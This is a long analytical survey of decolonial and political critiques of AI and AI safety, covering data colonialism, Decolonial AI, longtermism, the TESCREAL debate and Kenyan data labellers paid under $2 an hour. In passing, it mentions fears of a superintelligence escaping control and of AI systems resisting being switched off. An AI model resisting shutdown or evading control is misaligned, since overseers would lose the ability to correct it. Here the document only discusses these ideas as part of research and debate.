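Certain beliefs make all this seem natural. Business writers call data "the new oil", as if it lay in the ground, but someone had to reorganise people's lives to produce it. In January 2019, the day after a $57 million fine over its privacy practices, Google said that data was more like sunlight. Couldry and Mejias object that sunlight belongs to nobody and never runs out, so the comparison hides the question of who owns data. Another belief is that more tracking always means progress. The belief they consider deepest is that processing huge amounts of data yields the highest kind of knowledge, which entitles companies to collect the data. They compare this to the colonisers' claim to superior reason, and quote Quijano's criticism of that claim.

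They accept some uses of data. Couldry told the Harvard audience that he had used a bus app to get there and was happy with it as long as it collected nothing else about him. But they oppose schemes to pay people for their data, because payment would legitimise the collection.

### Why they call it colonialism

Shoshana Zuboff's *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019) describes much of the same behaviour without calling it colonial. Couldry and Mejias read the book as being about the misconduct of a few American companies, which reform could correct. They think the change is much wider, since employers track warehouse workers, logistics firms track every parcel, and, by IBM's account, 80 per cent of the important data is internal to corporations and unrelated to social media. The only precedent they see for such a large new supply of resources to exploit is the European seizure of land,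 minerals and labour that began around 1500.

Couldry and Mejias (2021), in *The decolonial turn in data and technology research*, also base their forecast on history. They draw on historians who argue that slavery and plantations were central to the growth of industrial capitalism, not a primitive stage before it. They suggest that if colonial plunder prepared the way for industrial capitalism over two centuries, the appropriation of data may be preparing the way for another kind of capitalism, which nobody can yet describe. This is speculative, and they admit that they do not know where the process will end.

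Couldry and Mejias's remaining reason for the colonial comparison concerns rule and knowledge. In *Table of Contents for The Costs of Connection*, they list four features of historical colonialism that they also find in data colonialism: the appropriation of resources, unequal social relations, unequal shares of the benefits, and ideologies that justify the rest. Capitalism can account for the first three. The claim that one part of the world knows best how everyone should live is harder to explain by profit alone, so the colonial comparison adds most there. They say that nothing today compares with slavery, and they treat violence as one of colonialism's methods rather than its core. Some critics replied that without brutal violence the methods are not colonial.

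Couldry and Mejias's theory of data colonialism gives less support than its name suggests to the charge that the North exploits the South. They argue that data colonialism has two centres, the United States and China, and works inside rich countries as well as outside them. Office workers in Boston and Nairobi are both subject to it, although Couldry and Mejias expect the consequences to be worst in places that older colonialism damaged. Showing that value flows from South to North would take country-by-country evidence on who supplies the data and who profits, which a comparison of the functions of older colonialism and data colonialism cannot provide. They accuse device makers, platforms, data brokers and the many businesses that depend on them, but not charitable foundations.

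### Colonial patterns in AI

Shakir Mohamed, Marie-Therese Png and William Isaac published *Decolonial AI* in 2020, writing in a personal capacity. Mohamed and Isaac worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, and Png was at Oxford. They used Quijano's idea of coloniality to look for colonial patterns of power in how people build and use algorithms, and grouped what they found under oppression, exploitation and dispossession.

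Algorithmic oppression is the use of automated systems in ways that keep some groups below others. Mohamed and colleagues cite predictive policing in New Delhi and biometric identity schemes in India and Kenya, but they explain most fully an American case in which hospitals used an algorithm to choose patients for extra care. The algorithm estimated how ill people were from how much their treatment had cost. Hospitals had spent less on Black patients than on other patients who were equally ill, so the algorithm selected Black patients less often.

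Algorithmic exploitation means that companies take unfair advantage of people who are often already marginalised. One form is badly paid data labelling, much of it done in former colonies. Another is testing unfinished systems on distant populations. According to Mohamed and colleagues, the British political consultancy Cambridge Analytica tested its tools in elections in Nigeria in 2015 and Kenya in 2017, partly because data protection was weaker there than in Britain, and intended to use them later in American and British campaigns. They call this "ethics dumping", the export of practices that would break the rules at home. This order of events fits Nigeria better than Kenya, which voted nine months after the 2016 American presidential election, on which the firm had already worked. Mohamed and colleagues reasonably ask why the firm's conduct caused an international scandal only once it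 affected Western democracies. They also find the pattern within rich countries, for example in New Orleans, where the data company Palantir and the police tested predictive policing without public approval.

Dispossession happens when rules concentrate power, assets or rights in a few hands. A 2019 review of AI ethics guidelines found that Africa, South and Central America and Central Asia were under-represented in the debate. At that year's G20 summit, India, Indonesia and South Africa refused to sign a declaration on data flows, the Osaka Track, because they thought it ignored their interests. The refusal is evidence that others had written the rules without them, but it also shows that large countries can refuse, which smaller ones may not be able to do. Mohamed and colleagues quote a 2017 prediction by the investor Kai-Fu Lee that most developing countries would have to bargain with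 China or the United States for AI software, and would come to depend economically on whichever country supplied it. If that happened, it would be neocolonialism in Nkrumah's sense.

Mohamed and colleagues propose three tactics. The first is a "critical technical practice", a term from the computer scientist Philip Agre, in which engineers question the assumptions and power relations in their work as they do it. The second is "reverse tutelage", in which people with power learn from people at the margins. For example, users of a system that scored comments for toxicity exposed its flaws, and the developers improved and documented later versions. The third is to build political communities that can shape, contest and reverse the use of AI, with the help of groups such as Deep Learning Indaba, which trains African researchers. Only the third would require engineers to give up any control, but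 Mohamed and colleagues say little about how such communities would get the power to reverse a company's decision.

### Whose values a safe system follows

Mohamed and colleagues include technical AI safety among the areas that a critical practice should cover. They describe the field much as its own researchers do, as the design of systems that are safe and aligned with human values. One of its main difficulties is the specification problem, a mismatch between what people want a system to do and what it does. While safety researchers try to remove this mismatch, Mohamed and colleagues ask whose values and goals define what "people want", and who has the power to put those values into the system. They conclude that researchers need to discuss "social safety" alongside technical safety.

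The hospital algorithm shows why both matter. A safety researcher could fairly call it a specification failure, since the designers wanted to find the sickest patients but had it look for the most expensive ones. Better engineering could fix that. But health systems had chosen to look for value for money, and Black patients had no say in that choice. A system that did exactly what its designers wanted could still harm people whose wishes the designers had never considered.

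The paper criticises the Asilomar principles, a set of guidelines for AI from a 2017 meeting in California, more strongly. The principles focused on autonomous weapons and on the safety of artificial general intelligence, meaning systems about as capable as people across most intellectual tasks. Mohamed and colleagues call both issues critical, but object that the principles did not address how conflict zones in developing countries face such risks first, how social safety differs from technical safety, or whose values the principles represented.

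Mohamed and colleagues include safety research in their colonial analysis, but in a fairly friendly way. They list value alignment and interpretability, the study of how AI systems reach their outputs, among the fields where they want new technical work. Of the charges that the word "colonial" covers, theirs is closest to the exclusion of local knowledge, and they put it as a question. They give no case in which safety researchers overlooked something that people in the Global South knew.

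### Why inclusion can leave power where it was

Chan, Okolo and colleagues (2021), in *The Limits of Global Inclusion in AI Development*, argue that bringing in more people from the South does not go far enough to address exclusion. They start from a ranking of countries by papers at two of the main machine learning conferences of 2020. Vietnam, in 27th place, ranked highest among countries in Latin America, Africa and Southeast Asia. The lists of the top 100 universities and top 100 companies included none from Africa or Latin America.

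People in the global South most often enter the industry by labelling data, and their participation is needed. Models trained on two widely used image collections, which lean heavily towards America and Europe, recognised bridegrooms less accurately in pictures from Ethiopia and Pakistan than in American ones. But the job offers no path to better work, because labellers learn few technical skills, often do not know what their work is for, and on anonymous platforms never meet the client who might train or promote them. The companies that own the systems keep the profits and pay labellers very little. A more diverse workforce can therefore improve the product without changing who owns it or who decides what to build.

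Research laboratories offer better jobs, but the decisions mostly stay at headquarters. Chan and colleagues cite a study of 62 AI labs belonging to Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft. The United States had 32 per cent of the labs and 68 per cent of the staff. If both figures cover the same labs, the average American lab had about four and a half times as many staff as the average lab abroad, a much wider gap than the factor of two that Chan and colleagues mention. Only four of the labs were in Africa. Companies often expand by buying start-ups or joining up with universities, which favours places that already have a technology industry. When they open labs elsewhere, they may bring in leaders from outside. To head its lab in Ghana, Google recruited someone originally from Senegal who was working at Facebook in California.

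Chan and colleagues also cite work on "participation-washing", in which a project gains moral legitimacy merely because somebody took part. They want companies to train labellers to build models and to appoint local people to senior management. Masakhane, a network of African researchers working on African languages, makes a similar demand. It offers to put outsiders in touch with annotators and translators, but its members insist that "we are researchers".

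The most ambitious proposal from Chan and colleagues is for governments to adopt an AI version of import substitution, in which a country protects and subsidises a new industry until it can compete abroad. The state would pay for education and infrastructure, fund domestic developers, and limit how much foreign companies could profit from AI in the country. South Korea built up Samsung and the steelmaker POSCO this way. Chan and colleagues warn that the policy can fail badly where a state lacks skilled people, foreign currency or the capacity to work with business, and many of the countries they have in mind lack at least one of these.

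Their figures establish inequality and show that taking part in the industry is not the same as controlling it, but they are weaker evidence of extraction. Chan and colleagues trace the gap to colonial plunder and call data labelling a continuation of that history, but South Korea was also a colony, ruled by Japan until 1945, so a colonial past does not determine a country's place in the industry. They also acknowledge that all four of them had studied and were working at North American institutions, which limited their perspective.

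### Existential risk redefined from the South

The writers discussed so far said little about human extinction. The AI Now Institute, an American research organisation that studies the social effects of AI, published a lexicon of alternative ways to talk about the technology. In one entry, *Existentially Adverse Outcomes from AI in the Global South*, Singh and Vale object that the usual discussion of extinction reflects the concerns of the North and focuses on a single catastrophe that strikes all of humanity, such as an asteroid or a superintelligent machine that escapes control.

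Singh and Vale redefine existential risk. Following earlier work on "boring apocalypses", they consider a society's exposure (how far a hazard reaches it) and vulnerability (how badly it copes) as well as the hazard itself. A shock that a rich country absorbs may destroy livelihoods in a country without unemployment insurance or a well-funded government. Several smaller pressures can also add up to a catastrophe that none of them would cause alone. "Existentially adverse outcomes" can therefore happen to particular populations without a superintelligence or a threat to everyone.

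Singh and Vale give three examples of the dangers of AI. Northern militaries use partly autonomous weapons in the Middle East and Africa, and in 2021 a United Nations panel reported on the use of such weapons against retreating forces in Libya. Automation threatens jobs that rich countries had moved abroad, such as call-centre work in the Philippines. AI hardware requires minerals from the South and becomes electronic waste that is sent back there. Singh and Vale say these dangers are as large and as morally significant as those that theorists of existential risk predict.

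Singh and Vale do not show this. Deaths from drone strikes and the loss of call-centre jobs are serious harms, but they offer no estimate that would put these harms on the scale of human extinction, and the gap is enormous for people who count future generations. They apply the word "existential" to threats to a population rather than to humanity. Such threats are reasonable to care about, but changing the word's meaning does not refute anyone who uses it in the older sense. Their point about vulnerability is more useful, because it also applies to severe AI risks. If a very capable system did cause a disaster, countries with weak institutions would probably suffer first.

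Singh and Vale also use the philosopher Nick Bostrom's own categories against him. Bostrom's existential catastrophes include a future in which humanity reaches technological maturity in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed". Singh and Vale argue that a future with safe superintelligence should qualify if achieving it caused ecological collapse and misery among vulnerable people. It would if the damage were permanent, as Bostrom's definition requires, but much poverty and pollution can be reversed.

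They conclude that "far-off AI apocalypses" distract from present harm. AI's progress since then has made "far-off" much harder to defend, and they give no evidence that attention to one danger reduced attention to the other. They note that a largely Northern agenda affects which problems get studied with limited funds. This is as close as any of these authors came to discussing EA's donors. Singh and Vale cite Toby Ord as a theorist of existential risk, not as an advocate of EA, and they name no funder. Between 2018 and 2021, the colonial critique of AI focused on companies, the governments that bought or regulated their systems, and the habits of researchers.

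## 2021 to 2024: the critique of longtermism and AI safety

Émile Torres, a philosopher who had belonged to the longtermist movement for years, became its best-known critic in 2021. In a short book and in essays for *Current Affairs* and *Aeon*, Torres argued that longtermism encourages rich people to neglect the present poor, and could even justify harming them, for the sake of people who may never exist. Colonial critics of AI had mostly written about companies, whereas Torres wrote about the beliefs of donors who fund work on existential risk. As a result, EA itself now faced the charge that its doctrine justifies domination.

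### How future people outweigh present ones

Assumed numbers make the longtermist argument easier to follow. Suppose a charity can save a life for $5,000, so a donor with $1 billion can save 200,000 people who are alive now. Suppose also that a trillion people will live in the future if humanity survives, and that spending $1 billion on AI safety would cut the risk of extinction by one in a million. The expected gain is a trillion divided by a million, or one million lives, which is five times as many as the charity would save. If the spending cuts the risk by only one in a hundred million, the expected gain falls to 10,000 lives, and the charity saves twenty times as many. The two options have the same expected gain if the spending cuts the risk by one in five million.

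Nobody knows which of these cuts in risk $1 billion would buy. Torres objects more to the assumed number of future people. In Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, a public conversation in 2023 with the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, Torres cited Nick Bostrom's estimate of 10⁵⁸ future people, all of them digital and living in computer simulations, and compared it with the 1.3 billion people now living in multidimensional poverty. With that many lives at stake, the expected benefit of cutting extinction risk by two in 10⁵³ would match the 200,000 people the charity saves, so almost any project that claims to reduce the risk could rank above malaria nets. Gebru said that someone had made this kind of argument to her more than ten years earlier, with a probability that began with a long row of zeros, and that she had found it ridiculous.

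*Response to Torres' 'The Case Against Longtermism'*, a post on the EA movement's forum, concedes that Bostrom's early writing invited this complaint but argues that longtermists no longer need such numbers. It argues that there would be trillions of future people even if humanity never left Earth, and that the probabilities are also larger. Toby Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe this century at about one in six, and the post suggests that good policies, such as strong arms control, could reduce existential risk by 1 to 10 per cent.

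Even at the low end of that range, one per cent of one in six, the risk would fall by about one in 600. If the catastrophe were extinction and $1 billion could buy that reduction, it would save an expected 13 million of the 8 billion people alive today, and the donor could ignore future people altogether. Counting only the living, AI safety would match the charity if the money cut the risk by one in 40,000. This supports the claim in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, by the writer and EA defender Ozy Brennan, that Torres and longtermists really disagree about facts, since anyone who expects AI to threaten extinction within 30 years will worry about it whatever their philosophy. Brennan is right about people who share Ord's estimates. But if a donor expects only a tiny cut in risk and pays for it anyway, the argument depends entirely on the trillion future people.

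A high estimate of risk also makes the expected future smaller. If the chance of extinction stayed at one in six every century, with ten billion people born in each, humanity could expect about five more centuries after surviving this one. That means 50 billion future people instead of a trillion. Cutting this century's risk by one in a million would then save about 50,000 of them in expectation, far fewer than the charity saves now. Longtermists usually answer that the danger is temporary and will fall once humanity learns to manage its new technologies. They may be right, but this is another estimate that nobody can check.

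The calculation also treats a person who is never born as a loss, much like a death. Longtermists defend this with a thought experiment in which everyone on Earth becomes sterile. They argue that this would be bad both because the would-be parents would suffer and because nobody would be left to listen to music or laugh at a joke. Torres agrees that people today owe something to later generations, such as a stable climate and safely stored nuclear waste, but sees no duty to create as many people as possible. On that view, extinction is still terrible because of what it does to the people it kills, but most of the trillion people in the calculation no longer count as losses.

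Coefficient Giving, the largest EA funder, has never followed the calculation to its conclusion. When it was called Open Philanthropy, it divided its money between causes that mainly help present people and causes that mainly help future people, which Brennan compares to picking the easy apples from many trees. This division limits how much funding the poor can lose to future people, but the funder chooses the shares, and money it spends on AI safety still cannot go to bed nets.

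### Beckstead on rich and poor countries

Torres's most damaging evidence was a passage in the doctoral thesis that the philosopher Nick Beckstead completed in 2013. The thesis argues that what matters most, in expectation, is how an action affects the path of humanity over millions of years or longer. Beckstead wrote that "saving lives in poor countries may have significantly smaller ripple effects" because rich countries innovate more and their workers produce more. He concluded that, other things being equal, saving a life in a rich country may well matter more.

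Torres read this as support for a global hierarchy. Torres argued that if longtermists accept it, they should favour the rich over the extremely poor, which would reinforce "racial subordination" and white privilege. Torres called this white supremacy in the sense some academics use, in which white people benefit from and help maintain a system that preserves the legacy of colonial privilege. Most readers take the term to mean the belief that white people are superior and should dominate others, by violence if necessary.

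Nothing in the passage supports that second meaning. Beckstead held that all the lives had the same worth in themselves and was comparing only their side effects. The passage is a few sentences in a 198-page thesis. At the time, Beckstead was giving thousands of dollars to charities in poor countries out of a student income of about $20,000 a year. Beckstead had joined Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity, when it dealt only with global poverty, and had founded its first American group.

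Other longtermists answered that other things are never equal, because saving a life costs far more in a rich country. If it costs a hundred times as much, the ripple effects would have to be a hundred times as large before a donor should prefer saving lives there, and nobody has shown a difference close to that. Inequality may also destabilise the world, in which case favouring the rich would have bad ripple effects too.

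These replies defeat the claim that longtermism tells donors to abandon the poor. But they do not refute the principle itself, which would matter wherever saving a life cost about the same in rich and poor countries. In a pandemic, for example, a body with a fixed stock of vaccine might save about as many lives per dose in a rich country as in a poor one. Under Beckstead's reasoning, the vaccine should then go to the rich country. The reasoning also takes the present distribution of innovation as given. A reader of Quijano would ask how far colonial rule produced that distribution, since the principle could reward countries for an advantage they had partly taken from others. Torres did not show that any funder had relied on the passage, so it supports the charge of a colonial doctrine only by showing what longtermism could justify in unusual cases.

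Torres also quoted too selectively. One of the essays quotes Bostrom's description of a catastrophe that humanity survives as "a giant massacre for man, a small misstep for mankind". Torres left out the next sentence, in which Bostrom wrote that perhaps people should simply view both extinction and the collapse of civilisation as "unimaginably bad outcomes".

The forum post compares the treatment of future people to racism and colonialism, because people alive today impose burdens on them and they have no vote or other way to affect the present. It describes as ironic the accusation of white supremacy against a movement that speaks for the voiceless. But future people can never contradict whoever claims to represent them, whereas GiveWell's respondents in Ghana and Kenya could at least give answers its staff did not expect. The comparison therefore gives longtermists a strong reason to care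 who makes the estimates.

A co-director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk partly agreed in a comment under the post. The co-director, who is Irish and described Ireland's culture as overwhelmingly defined by the harms of colonialism, said Torres's language was so upsetting that it made discussion impossible. But the co-director also accepted that a community drawn mostly from elite British universities and parts of the United States would probably miss important values, and that its plans for humanity's future would lack legitimacy.

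### From FTX to Gebru's essay

Until late 2022, most critics attacked what effective altruists believed. In September 2022, *Defective Altruism*, published in Current Affairs, mocked the movement's name as self-righteous and said its philosophy "offers nothing to movements for global justice". Critics turned to the movement's money that November, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was one of EA's largest funders and its most famous example of "earning to give", taking a well-paid job in order to donate the income. The staff of the FTX Future Fund, a charity led by Beckstead, resigned as the company collapsed. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later.

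Torres had warned that people who believe they are securing a utopia may come to think that any means are justified, and the fraud at FTX seemed to fit that warning. Brennan replies that effective altruists universally condemned the fraud, that every large movement contains some people who do evil, and that 80,000 Hours had consistently advised against harmful careers. This is a fair defense of the movement's advice, but it does not settle whether the movement's leaders had asked enough questions while the donations were arriving. The affair has little to do with colonialism, because FTX's customers lost money wherever they lived, but it showed how much AI safety had come to depend on one fortune.

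Gebru wrote about that dependence in WIRED's *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’*, published on 30 November 2022. She had co-led Google's ethical AI team until 2020, when she refused to take her name off a paper about the dangers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Gebru says Google fired her, while Google says she resigned, according to TIME's *Timnit Gebru*. Her essay describes EA as overwhelmingly white and male and argues that its billionaires had turned AI research towards preventing an imagined apocalypse. She wrote that in doing so they had helped start a race to build systems that were already harming marginalised people.

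Gebru's account begins with OpenAI, which Elon Musk, Peter Thiel and others founded in 2015 with a pledge of $1 billion and a mission to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) that benefits everyone. Five years later OpenAI released the language model GPT-3, and other companies hurried to build larger ones. Former OpenAI executives founded Anthropic, which called itself a safety company and raised $704 million within a year, mostly from donors linked to EA. EA money also paid for student groups and courses at elite universities. The Future Fund was due to sponsor a safety workshop at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, with $100,000 in prizes for the best papers. Gebru wrote that she had never seen such a sum in any academic field and that "research priorities follow the funding."

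FTX and its sister firm put $500 million into Anthropic, about 71 per cent of that first $704 million, so Gebru was right about the company's early money. Her claim that EA drove the wider race is weaker. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, whereas Microsoft's investment reached a reported $10 billion in 2023. Musk and Thiel had spoken at EA conferences, but that does not make their investments EA money. Two of her main examples of recklessness are Meta and Stability AI, but she does not connect either company to EA funding. Meta withdrew its Galactica model after three days because it wrote authoritative-sounding nonsense about eating crushed glass. Stability AI objected to a safeguard, dismissing a rival's restrictions on generated faces as "paternalistic".

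EA donors probably influenced which questions safety researchers asked more than how fast companies built models. Later studies examine donors' influence on the field more directly. A reader on the movement's forum accepted most of the harms Gebru listed but rejected her view that money had captured the research. The reader suggested that effective altruists could best disprove that view by working on those harms.

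Gebru did not call any of this colonial, though one of her examples comes close to a colonial critique. Te Hiku Media, a Māori organisation, built language technology for te reo Māori under a licence based on guardianship, so that Māori people benefit first from their own data. She contrasted it with Stability AI, which collected artists' work without their consent. The people who supplied Te Hiku Media's data also controlled it, and a grant from a sympathetic foreign funder would not by itself have given them that control.

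### Seven ideologies and their family tree

Gebru and Torres were by then writing a paper together and kept having to explain which movements each AI leader belonged to. To save space, they coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven of these movements. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, published in the journal *First Monday* in 2024, argues that these ideologies drive the attempt to build AGI and that they descend from eugenics, the project of improving humanity by controlling who is born.

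| Ideology | Central idea | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to become more than human | Julian Huxley's 1957 essay; an organised movement from the late 1980s |
| Extropianism | Intelligence, life and free markets should expand without limit | Extropy Institute, 1988 |
| Singularitarianism | Machines that improve themselves will soon surpass people | The word dates from 1991 |
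| Cosmism | Our successors should spread through space and re-engineer the universe | Nineteenth-century Russia; Ben Goertzel's manifesto, 2010 |
| Rationalism | People can train themselves to reason better, above all about AI | Eliezer Yudkowsky's website LessWrong, 2009 |
| Effective altruism | Evidence and calculation show how to do the most good | Centre for Effective Altruism, 2011 |
| Longtermism | Effects on the far future matter most | The word dates from 2017 |

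Gebru and Torres begin their genealogy with what they call the first wave of eugenics. Francis Galton coined the word "eugenics" in 1883, and his followers encouraged people they considered fit to have children and tried to prevent others from having any. California sterilised people under such a programme from 1909 to 1979, and Nazi Germany used it as a model.

Huxley is the link to the second. He wrote in 1957 that humanity could "transcend itself", and two years later he became president of the British Eugenics Society. By the 1990s transhumanists hoped to achieve this with genetic engineering and other new technologies, which might change people within one generation and could leave the choice to individuals. Torres calls this "liberal eugenics" and doubts it would stay liberal in practice.

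The later connections are mostly through people and money. Bostrom took part in the Extropian movement, co-founded the World Transhumanist Association, helped found longtermism, and ran an Oxford institute that shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism. Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, an online guide to the paper, reports that Thiel gave more than $1.6 million to Yudkowsky's research institute and was an early investor in DeepMind. DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg had earlier suggested the term "artificial general intelligence" to Goertzel, who wanted to build "transhuman AGI". Gebru said that reading Goertzel convinced her that the link to eugenics was direct.

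Jaiswal's (2025) summary of the paper, also titled *The TESCREAL Bundle*, lists four things that Gebru and Torres say the seven ideologies have in common: shared origins and members, a belief in both paradise and apocalypse, discriminatory attitudes, and great influence through wealthy supporters. The evidence for discriminatory attitudes is the most troubling. Leading members of the Extropians' mailing list ranked races by intelligence in 1996. Several prominent longtermists have approvingly cited Charles Murray, known for his claims about race and IQ. Carla Cremer, a former effective altruist, described an internal measure of job candidates that would have subtracted points from anyone with a normal IQ of 100.

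### How "safety" could protect a company

Gebru and Torres argue that companies can use the language of safety to avoid responsibility, in roughly three steps. A company first says that AGI could destroy humanity, which makes its product sound enormously powerful. It then presents itself as one of the few groups careful enough to build it. Finally, regulators and journalists discuss the hypothetical catastrophe while the company sells products that already cause harm. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, published on the website of DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded after leaving Google, accuses the AGI movement of using the words "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to "evade accountability". In the Truthdig conversation, Gebru gave the example of OpenAI, which asked the US Congress for regulation but said it might have to leave the European Union when the EU prepared some.

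That example shows a company preferring rules it could accept, as companies in many industries do. To prove the larger claim, a critic would need a case where talk of extinction led a regulator to drop or weaken a rule about present harm. The separate dispute over whether such talk has had that effect became much more intense in 2023.

The paper's argument about testing is better, and it does not depend on its claims about eugenics. Engineers test a bridge or a drug against a defined purpose, but a system that is supposed to do anything has no such purpose, so nobody can write a complete set of tests for it. Gebru and Torres want developers to build tools for particular tasks instead, such as translating one language. Researchers who fear extinction agree that very general systems are hard to test, and some of them, including Yudkowsky, also want companies to stop building such systems. Gebru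 and Torres's doubt that work on AGI counts as science or engineering is much less convincing now that general systems have improved enormously, but that improvement has also made their point about testing more urgent.

Critics also discuss the people whose labour makes the systems work. *Time* reported in 2023 that OpenAI relied on workers in Kenya to build its filters. They labelled accounts of violence, hate speech and sexual abuse, some for as little as $1.32 an hour, and said the work had left them "mentally scarred". Gebru told the Truthdig audience about one man who said he had lost his family because of five months of this work. The labels helped make ChatGPT less likely to produce such material, so in this case making a product safer for its users harmed workers in a poor country.

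In the paper, the workers are an example of how companies escape accountability by presenting software as an independent mind. Gebru added in the conversation that anyone who takes a cosmic view can treat such suffering as a blip on the way to utopia. She did not show that anyone at OpenAI thought this way when the company agreed to the contract, and a wish to save money explains the wage just as well. Gebru herself said regulators could deal with much of the harm as they would with a "normal corporation", by checking where companies get their data and how they treat workers.

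### Eugenics and colonialism are different charges

Gebru and Torres's main accusation is about eugenics. DAIR lists the attitudes inherited from eugenicists as racism, xenophobia, classism, ableism and sexism. In one conversation, Gebru said she had been primarily interested in "the eugenics angle" of the movement to build AGI. She brought in colonialism only near the end, when she traced the present dangers of AI to "very old ideas of imperialism, colonization, centralization of power" and the pursuit of profit. Torres's later reference entry, *TESCREAL*, separates the two criticisms further. It counts worker exploitation among the consequences of the AGI race and the seven ideologies among its root causes.

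The charges of eugenics and colonialism also need different evidence. Eugenicists rank people by supposed quality and try to change who is born, and in Britain and the United States they did this largely to their own poor and disabled citizens. Colonial powers rule another people and take what they have. Torres says that longtermists want to "plunder the cosmos", but as far as anyone knows, nobody lives in the places they would plunder, so this is colonisation in a much weaker sense. Torres also cites Peter Singer's book *Should the Baby Live?*, which defended ending the lives of some severely disabled newborns. If the book reveals a prejudice, that prejudice concerns disability, so it isn't evidence of a colonial attitude towards Kenya or Ghana.

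Both histories involve the ranking of races, which Quijano put at the centre of coloniality. Evidence that influential people in AI still rank races by intelligence would therefore support a charge of coloniality. It would not show extraction or outside control, because how much a donor controls abroad need not depend on whether the donor is racist. *Whose Safety?* (2026) connects the two histories more explicitly by combining the TESCREAL argument with the work of the Jamaican theorist Sylvia Wynter, who argued that the West presents its idea of "Man" as all of humanity although it leaves many people out. On this reading, a plan to save humanity can exclude Black people without mentioning race. That is a reason to examine whom a plan protects, although a plan that prevented extinction would protect everyone.

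### Does an idea's ancestry count against it?

Bad origins do not make an idea false. Ronald Fisher, the statistician who did most to introduce random assignment into experiments, was a committed eugenicist, but randomised trials work, and economists used one to show that a charity had harmed health care in Uganda. *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, a post on the EA Forum, uses the origins of the critics' ideas against them. It traces what Gebru and Torres say about secular religion to Christian theology of the early and middle twentieth century, but that history, even if correct, doesn't show whether they are right.

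An idea's ancestry can still be useful evidence, because it can point to an old assumption that survives in a newer theory. If the people planning AGI think of intelligence as a single quantity that makes some beings more valuable, the history of eugenics is a good reason to examine that assumption. Ancestry can also weaken trust in a belief that people hold only because they inherited it. But the fear that an AI system might resist being switched off does not depend on Huxley's ideas, and researchers can test for such behaviour without any view about human enhancement.

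The claimed descent from eugenics fits transhumanism well, but EA's work on poverty less so. That work began separately, with Singer's arguments about famine and economists' trials, and became connected to transhumanism later, through shared members and funders. Gebru replies that eugenicists also wanted to do the most good possible, but so did the people who eradicated smallpox. Members' recent statements and actions, such as citing Murray or scoring applicants by IQ, are much better evidence against the movement than its ancestry.

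### Do the seven groups make one target?

Brennan accepts that the acronym describes something real. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research indefinitely because he thinks nobody knows how to build a superintelligent system that would not kill everyone. The investor Marc Andreessen thinks that people who delay AI will be responsible for deaths it could have prevented. Yet both assume that human minds are not unique, that AI will largely determine the future, and that humanity's descendants can and should spread through space. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would look alike to a medieval peasant because both believe in elections, and an outsider can learn a lot from noticing such shared premises.

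Some critics wrongly assume that people who share a premise also share the beliefs others draw from it. An effective altruist can worry about AI without wanting to become posthuman or settle other planets. The forum reply to Torres's book makes the same point about longtermism. Ord and others propose a "long reflection", in which humanity would make itself safe before deciding what to do with its future, and it might decide to stay human and stay on Earth. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) describes the TESCREAL groups as "distinct but overlapping communities", which is more cautious than calling them a single movement. The writer R. U. Sirius, a longtime associate of transhumanism, asked in *TESCREALism. Has The Silicon Valley Ruling Class Gone To Crazy Town?*, an interview with Torres, whether many people accept the whole TESCREAL bundle.

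James Hughes, who directs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, and Eli Sennesh, a researcher at Vanderbilt University, object from the left in their essay *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL*. For *Are We Living in Fast Times?* (2025), Bungacast invited them to discuss the acronym's flaws, the limits of "bourgeois futurism" and possible alternatives. If a left-wing futurism is possible, hoping that technology will transform human life does not commit anyone to the politics of Thiel or Musk, so a critic would have to attack those politics directly.

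Torres answers the charge of lumping people together by arguing that those who fear AGI and those who want to speed it up imagine nearly the same paradise and differ mainly over how likely AGI is to kill everyone first. Gebru adds that the same people attend the same conferences and fund one another's organisations. Musk signed an open letter in 2023 calling for a pause in AI development and founded his own AI company a few months later. Torres's and Gebru's points support treating the groups as a social network with a common picture of the future, which is enough to explain why a few ideas spread so quickly among wealthy people.

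People who disagree about a probability can act in opposite ways, so assigning blame is not enough. A government that followed Yudkowsky would stop companies from training more powerful models, while one that followed Andreessen would let them continue. Brennan points out that Torres also supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one. On whether to halt development, the most important practical question about AGI, Torres is closer to Yudkowsky than Andreessen is.

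## From 2022: who does the work behind AI, who bears its costs and who gains

The Kenyan workers whom Gebru and Torres cited are the best-documented case in the colonial critique of AI. Perrigo (2023) reported the case for *Time* in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, using payslips, contracts and interviews with four of the workers. They worked for Sama, a San Francisco company that labels data for technology firms and employs people in Kenya, Uganda and India. Sama calls itself an "ethical AI" company and claims to have helped lift more than 50,000 people out of poverty.

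### What OpenAI paid and what the workers took home

In late 2021 OpenAI signed three contracts with Sama, worth about $200,000 in total, for labelling written descriptions of sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. Around three dozen people did the work. OpenAI agreed to pay Sama $12.50 an hour. The junior labellers, who made up most of the teams, took home between $1.32 and $1.44 an hour after tax, and the people who checked their labels took home up to $2. Workers therefore took home about 11 to 16 per cent of the hourly rate OpenAI paid.

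Sama said that workers could earn between $1.46 and $3.74 an hour after tax, which would be 12 to 30 per cent of the $12.50, but it would not say which jobs paid the higher amounts. It added, reasonably, that the $12.50 also had to cover offices, benefits and team leaders. The figures are good evidence that the workers received a small part of the price. They are weaker evidence of how much value Kenya lost, because they do not show how much of the remainder Sama spent in Kenya and how much left the country.

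The pay was low by local standards, but not extraordinarily so. The minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi was $1.52 an hour at the time, slightly more than a junior labeller's take-home pay, though the minimum may be a figure before tax. Unlike receptionists, labellers had to read about child abuse. They said they were expected to read 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, some over a thousand words long, and that counselling was rare and unhelpful. Sama said the number was 70 passages and that therapists were available at any time.

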